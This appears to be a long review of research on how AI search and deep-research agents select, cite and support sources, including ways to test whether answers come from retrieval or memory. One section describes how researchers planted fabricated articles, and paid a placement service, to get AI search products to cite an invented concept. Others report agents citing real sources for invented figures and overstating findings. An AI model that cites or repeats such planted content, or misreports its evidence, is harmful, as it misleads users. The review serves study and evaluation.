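The first three count one and a half times as much as the others in the overall score, which has a maximum of 100. Jin and colleagues collected 3,996 sources that twelve systems returned for 100 questions. Eight of the systems were language models, three were search tools for AI developers (Exa, Tavily and Gensee), and one was Google Search, from which they took the top five results. Another language model graded the sources. On 45 sources that two graduate students had also graded, its average error relative to their grades ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness.

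GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4 and Gensee with 81.8. The other nine systems, including Google Search, scored between 78.3 and 81.5, so their ranking is not very informative. GPT-5 led on six of the eight measures but scored below Google on relevance (3.92 against 3.95). Only 16% of the sources GPT-5 cited appeared in the first five pages of Google's results, compared with 55% of Tavily's.

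GPT-5's lead is the most reliable result in both studies, because two research groups found it using different questions and measures. Jin and colleagues' claim that better sources lead to better answers has less support. On 20 questions that require several steps of research, GPT-5 also answered correctly most often (18.3%), but GPT-4o, which had the third-best sources of the eight models, did so least often (5.0%).

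### Search engine or model

Seo and colleagues infer that the choice of sources depends mostly on the provider's search system and is largely outside the model's control. They report that the provider, meaning the company behind the model, explains 96% of the variance in suitability and 88% of the variance in how well pages support claims. If they are right, a company that wants its agent to cite better sources should change the search engine rather than the model.

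The 96% describes only the differences between the ten models' average scores, which make up about 4% of all the variation in suitability. The rest is variation among citations from the same model. Knowing the company therefore helps an evaluator very little in judging whether a particular citation is suitable.

Two models from the same company use the same search tool, but they may also share training data, training methods and standing instructions, any of which could affect which sources they cite. Even with the same search tool, GPT-5 mini cited unsuitable sources almost twice as often as GPT-5 did. The best evidence that the search engine affects the suitability of sources comes from Perplexity's two models. The reasoning version, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, had far fewer unsupported citations (18.0% against 34.1%), but its share of unsuitable sources was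 no lower. In an appendix, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of the search from the effect of the model.

Separating them takes an experiment that changes one and keeps the other fixed. Jin and colleagues ran a small one with two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and two search tools. These are the overall scores for source quality:

| | Tavily | Gensee |
|---|---|---|
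| DeepSeek without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

A better search tool adds 5.9 points to the weakest combination and a reasoning model adds 5.7, but the two together add only 4.0. In this experiment, the model mattered about as much as the search tool.

Jin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that good search can replace reasoning and even outperform it. They base this on the model without reasoning scoring 0.2 points higher with Gensee than the reasoning model did with Tavily. If the eight measures are weighted as in the main results, the reasoning model with Tavily leads by 85.6 to 85.4. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee.

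A model still can't cite a page that its search engine doesn't return, and the products that Amani and colleagues studied received very different search results. Evaluators should therefore name the search tool along with the model, and not assume that the model will cite equally good sources with a different tool.

### When sources disagree

If an agent retrieves pages that contradict each other, its answer depends on which page it follows. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the type of source affects this choice. They gave models two tables about an invented person, building or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each table carried the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. The models had to choose between the two answers, and the researchers measured how much adding the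 source names shifted the probability of each. Because everything was invented, the models could not rely on their own knowledge.

The 13 models, all with downloadable weights, came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Overall, they chose government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Overall, the models also tended to choose newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

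Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's table, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two different users vouched for a single copy of the table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's table. The models therefore responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind a claim. This is a problem for web search, where many sites copy the same story. Telling the models to consider the sources and ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. For one small model, extra training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

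Schuster and colleagues also tried a version in which the models could reply that the question can't be answered. That reply would often be sensible when two equally plausible tables come from unfamiliar sources. Most models rarely chose it, and seven of the 13 gave it an average probability below 4%.

These results may not hold for current agents, because the models are from 2024 and 2025 and picked an answer without searching or reasoning. But the experiment shows that a model can favour some types of source even when no search engine is involved, which is another reason not to attribute all differences in citations to search.

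It is less clear which sources a model *should* favour. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking is right in every context, because lobbyists can capture institutions and because members of marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account. The same objection applies to the matrix, which never scores official sources below 4. If someone asks whether a police force broke the law, the matrix would give the force's own denial a 5.

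### How weak sources get into answers

AI search products often cite sites where anyone can post. Liu and colleagues found that, of the ten sites each product cited most, between six and ten let ordinary users publish. They then opened new accounts on 22 publishing platforms and found it fairly easy to both register and post on 15.

In April 2026 they tested whether such posts would make their way into AI search answers. They invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web, wrote articles about it and posted them on nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Each article contained signs of authority, such as statistics and quotations, and distinctive phrases or numbers that would show whether an answer had drawn on it. They did the same for an opinion on a familiar topic and for an invented product, then questioned ten AI search products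 every day for a week.

Eight of the ten products cited the invented concept within seven days. Four of the eight mainly serve the English-language web, as Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. DeepSeek and Qwen did not cite it. The other two topics did much worse:

| Topic of the posts | Products that cited them | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated their details |
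|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on a familiar topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages include only the products that cited the posts, from the first day they did so. Across all 1,004 answers from the week, 17.5% cited a post and 7.5% repeated its details.

The invented concept was the easiest case because no other page on the web discussed it, so an agent could only cite the posts or report that it had found nothing reliable. The results for the familiar topic are a better guide to everyday questions, where a new post competes with many older pages. But people also ask about obscure products, small companies and rare diseases, for which a handful of posts may make up most of the search results.

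A product can cite a source without adopting its claims. Perplexity cited the posts about the concept in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated their distinctive details, whereas Doubao, a Chinese assistant, repeated them in 65.7%. Liu and colleagues recorded whether answers cited the posts and whether they repeated those details. These measures don't show whether an answer warned the reader that the concept rested on a few recent posts.

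Where a post appeared mattered more than how many posts there were. In a separate test, articles on platforms that the AI products often cite showed up sooner than matching articles elsewhere. A self-hosted WordPress blog was still uncited after a week and 40 posts. In January 2026, however, a contributor to Search Engine Journal used a personal blog to publish a story about a Google search update that never happened. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated it as fact within 24 hours. Established blogs may have an advantage over new ones.

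Companies already sell this kind of placement. For $14, Liu and colleagues hired one to promote an invented research topic. It put up 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search product cited a post within the hour. The method can work, but a single purchase isn't enough to tell how often. According to Southern's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026), Google's spam rules now prohibit attempts to manipulate its AI answers but are difficult to enforce.

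False pages can also imitate more respectable types of source. In 2024 a researcher posted two preprints about an invented disease, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, ThePrint reports, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity were treating the disease as real. Under the matrix, these preprints would not count as research, provided that the judge recognised them as preprints. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a problem against which the matrix offers less protection. Unreliable search answers and a real company's fictional website made an investigative journalist fear having missed something major. Company websites pass the matrix on most subjects, and they score the same whether their content is true or invented.

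## Checking that the cited page supports the answer

A suitable source helps the reader only if it contains what the agent attributes to it. An evaluator can check this in four steps, beginning with the cheapest:

1. Does the address or reference number exist?
2. Does the page open?
3. Is the page about the subject of the sentence?
4. Does the page say what the sentence says?

Suppose an agent writes that the IMF's April forecast for German growth in 2026 is 0.9%, and cites a link. If the agent made up the link from the pattern of other IMF addresses, the citation fails the first check. If the link was real but the IMF has since removed the page, the citation fails the second. If the link opens an IMF report on Ghana's debt, the citation fails the third. If the link opens the April table, which covers German growth but gives a figure of 0.8%, the citation fails only the fourth.

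Software can run the first two checks in seconds. The third and fourth require reading the page, which an LLM judge usually does in large studies. Readers also notice a wrong figure less easily than a dead link, because they have to find the right row and column to check it.

### Invented addresses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page, and found that the share of invented links differs widely between systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro probably invented 13.3% of its links in deep research mode, in which an agent searches at length and writes a long report, while OpenAI's deep research agent probably invented 3.5%. About 10% of the OpenAI agent's links did not work, but most of those had once led to real pages.

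The paper concludes that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%), but the difference may be due more to Gemini than to deep research. Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI's deep research agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

Four older OpenAI models cited about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If the models had taken these links from search results, the archive should have had copies of at least a few, so many of the addresses probably came from the models' own knowledge.

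Websites that block automated visitors complicate the second check. The paper left out pages that blocked access, because 99.7% of them worked when tested in a real browser. Many belong to academic publishers, so an evaluator who counts a blocked page as a dead link will penalise agents for citing journals.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When three models could test their own links with a small program, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. But an agent can pass this test by replacing a dead link with any page that opens, so the evaluator still needs the later checks.

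### Real papers that do not support the claim

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave unsolved biomedical research questions to agents that could search medical databases. When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one agent wrote that efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 remained at about 91%. It cited a reference number from PubMed, the main US index of medical papers, but that number belongs to an ophthalmology study with no mention of vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the right trial in its text.

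Jeong checked 4,863 citations from three models with downloadable weights: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Only 0.7% had a reference that did not exist. One LLM judge found that 15.9% of the rest pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, and a second judge put the share at 10.6%. The first judge also found that another 46.7% supported the claim only in part and little more than a third supported it fully. The judges read only titles and abstracts, but a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a similar rate of 16.1%. In a small test, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judges did.

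Jeong concludes that agents in biomedicine almost never invent references, but the format of the references may explain much of this. PubMed numbers its records consecutively, so a made-up number in the right range usually belongs to some paper, whereas a made-up web address usually leads nowhere. A model that writes references from memory will therefore tend to fail the first check with web addresses and the third with PubMed numbers. GLM-5.1 is a partial exception. 15.3% of its references did not exist, but most of these were clinical trial registration numbers, which have far more gaps. The 0.7% rate of invented references is thus weak evidence that these agents look up their references more carefully than the agents that invented web addresses.

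Jeong also had a language model write reference answers to the questions. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers exist, but about 74% of the citations do not support the claims they are attached to. An evaluator who builds an answer key this way has to check its citations too.

Two of the three agents often stopped using their tools when the questions became harder. On 525 questions drawn mainly from lists of medical research priorities, GLM-5.1 gave 65% of its answers without any tool calls and DeepSeek-V4 gave 62%, compared with 22% for Qwen3.6. Many of these answers were abstentions. GLM-5.1 made no real attempt at 69% of the questions. Abstaining can be sensible when a question is unsolved, but an agent has to search to check whether it is still unsolved.

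Taking the tools away from GLM-5.1 hardly changed its results. On the 657 hardest questions, it gave a satisfactory answer to 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without. Jeong reports that removing tools also made little difference to GPT-5.5, which did somewhat better with them (66.7% against 60.8%). An answer counted as satisfactory if it earned at least half the points on a checklist that a language model wrote for that question. The checklist gives points for relevant facts and admissions of uncertainty as well as evidence, so an agent can do fairly well from memory.

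### How often the page supports the sentence

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer into statements and fills in two grids, each with one row per statement and one column per listed source. Grid C has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source, and grid S has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. All other cells are 0.

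citation accuracy = sum of (C × S) / sum of C

citation thoroughness = sum of (C × S) / sum of S

Multiplying the grids cell by cell gives C × S, which is 1 only where a statement cites a source that supports it. Accuracy is the share of the answer's citations that support their statements. Thoroughness is the share of all possible supporting citations that the answer includes.

Their example has seven statements and five sources. Six of the statements have citations:

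| Statement | Cites | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Source 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Sources 1 and 3 | Neither does |
| 4 | Source 2 | Yes |
| 5 | Source 5 | Yes |
| 6 | Source 4 | No |

Four of the seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Grid S contains ten 1s, because some sources support statements that do not cite them. For example, source 4 also supports statement 1. Citation thoroughness is therefore 4/10, or 40%.

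Statements 3 and 6 both cite pages that don't support them. None of the five sources supports statement 3, so the agent should search again or delete it. Another source on the list supports statement 6, so the agent only has to change the link.

Thoroughness is useful because an answer can reach 100% accuracy with a single safe citation. But low thoroughness often does the reader no harm. If ten newspapers in the list carry the same Reuters story and the answer links to one of them, thoroughness for that statement is only 10%, although one link is enough.

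In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested these systems on 303 questions, more than half of them about controversial topics:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements without support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
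| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

GPT-5's citations were far more accurate in deep research mode than with ordinary search, so accuracy in one mode is weak evidence of accuracy in another, even for the same model. Among the deep research systems, between a fifth and a half of citations were inaccurate.

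The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. About seven of the statements were relevant, but on average fewer than one of those had any support. Almost all the accurate citations would therefore have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another, and the judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human annotators' (0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match). The large differences between systems are probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

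Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied the checks in order to research reports by 14 models, treating the first two as one. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The other three models, all with downloadable weights, managed to produce a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of questions. These are six of the 11:

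| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures citation support, because the judge compares the claim only with the cited page. Their test is strict. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software tests all the uncited sentences before it against the same page, even though the citation may apply only to the last sentence. The judge also fails the claim in uncertain cases.

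These results add to the doubt about Seo and colleagues' low figure of 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Here, 31.1% of its claims failed, which is still a lower rate than most of its rivals had.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found much better results for Google's AI Overviews in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They entered popular searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 overviews and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Petrova (2026) reported this result to a wider audience in November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

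Most of the unsupported claims (7.0% of all claims) appeared on none of the cited pages. One such claim was that the ticket platform AXS sold tickets for the Coachella festival. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a flyby. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because Xu and colleagues did not read the videos and social media posts that many overviews cited. They calculate that the rate would be about 5.3% if these sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them. That calculation is too generous, because it treats claims as supported even when another cited page contradicts them. If only the claims that were missing from the pages they read are treated as supported, the rate is about 6.7%.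 The researchers also counted some claims about weather forecasts and school closures as unsupported only because the page had changed before they saved it.

Different methods explain part of the gap between the 11% for AI Overviews and the 23% to 61% for research reports. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Onweller and colleagues checked each claim against its own citation. Overviews of popular searches also contain simpler claims than research reports do.

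### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls an agent could make for each question. These are the shares of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
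| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Between 2 and 150 calls, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, which are relative drops of 79% and 28%. The paper reports the average drop as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. Yet at every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload: an agent that reads more pages finds it harder to keep track of which information came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. An agent with 150 tool calls probably also writes a longer report, makes more detailed claims and combines several pages in one sentence. If a sentence combines and cites three pages, the judge compares it with each page separately. The sentence can fail all three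 comparisons even if the agent kept perfect track of its sources.

The decline is also uneven. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and 21 between 100 and 150, but only 9 between 10 and 100, although the agent could search ten times as much. Some of these drops may be due to chance. The paper does not give the number of citations at each depth, and a figure like 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations (11 out of 14).

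A cleaner experiment would give the agent the same few useful pages each time, add more and more irrelevant ones, and ask for the same claims. If support still fell, overload would be the likely cause.

### Errors between cooperating agents

Some evidence suggests that agents have more trouble combining pages than reading many of them. It comes from research systems in which searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-source systems of this kind on 20 questions. It compared each agent's sentences only with the material that agent had received, so that errors already in the material did not count against the agent.

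They looked for four kinds of error. An agent may write something its material does not support, rely on a statement that reached it without a citation, leave out a citation it received, or keep only some of the necessary citations.

Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled outputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, even summaries of at most three search results at once contained mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the researchers' notes in 70.8%. Different models wrote these texts, however, so the number of pages may not be the only reason for the gap.

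An error can become harder to detect as it passes from one agent to the next. In one AI-Q run, the search tool summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon. The summary included a claim, found in none of the pages, that the office would feed tracking data into joint databases. A researcher agent copied the claim into its notes and attached links to the pages. The orchestrator then reworded the claim more cautiously, as a plan to share the data, and gave it to the reader with the same links, which worked and led to real articles on the right subject.

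Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. But their method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If a researcher agent wrote a wrong note and the orchestrator then also lost a citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The figure therefore shows where errors were last introduced, and the researcher agents may have contributed to more of them than the 14.8% attributed to them.

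The kinds of error also differed between the systems. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that the agent's material didn't support, and most of the others concerned citations. In MS-Agent, almost all of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, partly because some reports cited the system's internal notes, which a reader cannot open. TrajectoryKit used one small model for every role, and 95% of its errors were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often cited a real source for a precise statistic that it had invented.

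Giving AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. This is consistent with errors arising when agents combine and rewrite sources, but the gain is small given the statistical uncertainty of about four points on each figure.

### Lost qualifications

A sentence can pass all four checks and still mislead if it leaves out conditions that other passages in the sources make clear. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* calls this smoothing. To detect it, the paper uses one agent to collect passages from the cited documents that support a conclusion, and another to look for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

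Agents often extend a result beyond the conditions researchers tested. In one report, an agent described a family of AI models as less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), although according to the sources these models can be more prone to it when training data are scarce. In another, the agent listed three techniques for making models faster and concluded that together they would keep delays under control, although the sources included no test of the combination. Agents also tend to present progress on a problem as a solution. For example, an agent wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the sources, the method only eased.

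On one set of 65 research questions, 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Seo and colleagues found that 7.1% of individual citations were overstated, so smoothing still appears to be more common in conclusions that draw on many documents.

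An agent can also leave out one side of a debate, even when every sentence in its answer has an accurate citation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 55% to 95% of deep research answers to questions about controversial topics contained arguments for only one side.

Agents may smooth over a source's qualifications partly because they never see them. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. In a follow-up experiment, Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 received the full text of the documents they had cited and instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of conclusions that scored 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

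The agents in this experiment reached more accurate conclusions even though they had far more text to read than before. This does not refute the overload explanation, because the experiment measured how well conclusions reflect the evidence as a whole, not whether each citation supports its sentence. But it shows that reading more can improve a report if the agent reads the pages it cites instead of collecting more excerpts.

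## Telling retrieved answers from remembered ones

If an agent answers that the IMF's April forecast for German growth is 0.8% and links to the April table, the citation passes every check described so far. It would also pass if the agent had remembered the figure from training and then looked for a page with the same figure, so determining where the answer came from requires other tests.

### Citations that follow the wording

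Wallat and colleagues require that a cited page actually influenced the statement it supports, and they derive two tests from this. If someone changes the relevant fact on the page, the agent should change its statement or turn to other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant text to the pages, the agent should keep its citations as long as its answer stays the same.

The 2025 conference version of the paper reports an experiment with irrelevant text. The researchers gave Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them, 1,444 questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a phrase, usually only a few words long, for which the model had given a citation, pasted it into another passage and asked again. In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. After the researchers pasted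 "Carl Weathers" into a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage along with the two it had cited before.

When a new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% if the model had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

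The experiment by Wallat and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% is the share of planted phrases for which the model cited the altered passage, and it could do so while still citing the genuine ones. Some altered passages may also have contained enough information to answer the question. When the model was given only the altered passage, it produced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it was given passages it had originally cited.

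In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so an altered passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost it. Inserting four words into a passage the model had not cited moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages.

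They also measured how often the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything. This control matters most for passages that an answer already cites elsewhere. When any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 100% without planting and 79% to 90% after planting, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. The result is plausible, since an agent earns the full reward for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong passage.

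Both experiments show how a model picks its citations, but not where it got the answer. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model says Heath Ledger played the Joker and cites an article about Ledger. After they paste "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cites that summary instead. The model may have read the answer in the article both times and mislabelled it the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words of its claim.

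### Five tests

To find out where the answer came from, an evaluator can study the order of events in the tool log or change what the agent can see. For the question about German growth, the five main tests look like this:

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result that points to the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | Looks for the first appearance of 0.8% | The agent searches for "0.8%" before any page has given the figure |
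| Closed-book | Repeats the question without search tools | The agent still answers 0.8% |
| Missing pages | Removes every page that gives the figure | The agent still answers 0.8% |
| Recent facts | Asks about an edition published after training ended | The agent gives a figure from an older edition |
| Altered fact | Changes 0.8% to 0.6% on every page | The agent still answers 0.8% |

### Reading the tool log

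The log can show that an agent never retrieved a fact, but not that the agent took a fact from a page it did retrieve. The lack of retrieval is clearest when the agent made no tool calls, which often happened with hard questions in Jeong's study.

The order in which information appears is more informative. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), a study and benchmark, traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. The agents were working on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses 830 questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's collection of questions that take long searches to answer. BrowseComp-Plus adds a fixed library of about 100,000 documents and labels the ones that support each answer. For every model in this part of the study, more than half of the queries started from information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

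This share is probably much lower for everyday questions. Amani and colleagues found that most words in the first queries of ordinary chats come from the conversation. BrowseComp questions, by contrast, give clues to something without naming it, so the agent has to generate candidates before it can search for them. The method also requires access to the model's reasoning, and even then the model may have formed a guess before writing it down.

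### Repeating the question closed-book

Without search tools, models in *LiveBrowseComp* correctly answered up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions, which were designed to require browsing, and one model reached 62.0% on a Chinese counterpart. A good BrowseComp score is therefore weak evidence of good searching. Search tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score from 44.5% to 73.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 20.4% to 69.8%, so search contributed far more to DeepSeek's result, although their final scores were similar.

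The closed-book scores are generous, however, because a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, and the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain. The scores therefore include lucky guesses. An evaluator who wants to know what a model would answer without being pushed to guess could also run the test with permission to abstain.

A model that answers a question correctly without search (closed-book) could have answered from its own knowledge, but it may still have relied on the search results when it had them. If it fails closed-book several times and succeeds with search, the search contributed something, though possibly only a hint that helped the model recall the answer.

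### Removing the supporting pages

If an agent still gives the right answer after an evaluator has removed every page that supports it, the answer came from the model, unless the evaluator missed a page. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with BrowseComp-Plus. The agents could search as before, but the library now held only irrelevant documents and documents that looked relevant without containing the answer. These are the percentages of questions solved in at least one of four attempts:

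| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting pages |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that a failed search leads agents to give up correct answers they already had, and that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when it finds no support for it.

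It is debatable whether a user would want that. An agent that suspects the right answer, searches at length, finds nothing and reports that it has no adequate source is behaving well, but it scores zero here. The closed-book models also had to commit to a guess, whereas most of the searching agents had instructions to investigate rigorously and cross-check sources. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from caution, and some from agents that swapped a correct guess for a wrong name in a misleading document. The second is a fault, but the scores don't separate the two.

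### Asking about recent facts

Events that happen after a model's training ends can't be in its memory, so a correct answer about them must come from search or a lucky guess. *LiveBrowseComp* applies this principle in 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The benchmark excludes prominent events because models can pick them up within days through updates. It includes only questions that none of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

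All the models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, they did much worse than on BrowseComp. These are average scores over four attempts for seven of the eleven models:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
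| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops ranging from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. MiniMax M2.5, which had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, came last on the new questions. DeepSeek v3.2 did better there than several models that had been well ahead of it on BrowseComp, where it was the weakest.

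The new questions do not seem to be harder in general. People who tried both sets solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The agents most likely did worse on the new questions because they could not rely on remembered knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the search service they all used covers obscure pages from the past few weeks less well than older ones.

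A question can start from a recent fact and still have an older answer. One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 but asks for the year of an older one, and the answer is 2020. A model could guess such a year, so an evaluator should still run new questions closed-book. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a similar benchmark with 800 questions in English and Chinese, reports scores below 11% closed-book and below 50% with web tools. It also replaces old questions with new ones. Any test of this kind has to do so, because this spring's facts may be in the training data of next year's models.

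The test shows how well an agent handles facts it can't remember, but it doesn't show whether the agent retrieved or remembered any particular answer about older facts.

### Altering a fact on the page

An evaluator can test whether an answer depends on a page by changing the relevant fact on the page and checking whether the answer changes too. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2021. According to the overview in *BlindToChange* (2026), an early experiment found that models tended to give the answer they remembered instead of the one in the text. Later work used real corrections instead of invented facts and found that models updated their answers more often than earlier results had suggested.

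Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the method to answers with citations. They gave a model a question and five passages, and picked a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on its own knowledge. They discarded most cases in which it gave neither number or both.

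The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama 3.1, all small and now old, and they had no search tools. The share of remembered answers was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their remembered answers, about as often as to their other answers, even though the passages no longer contained the number.

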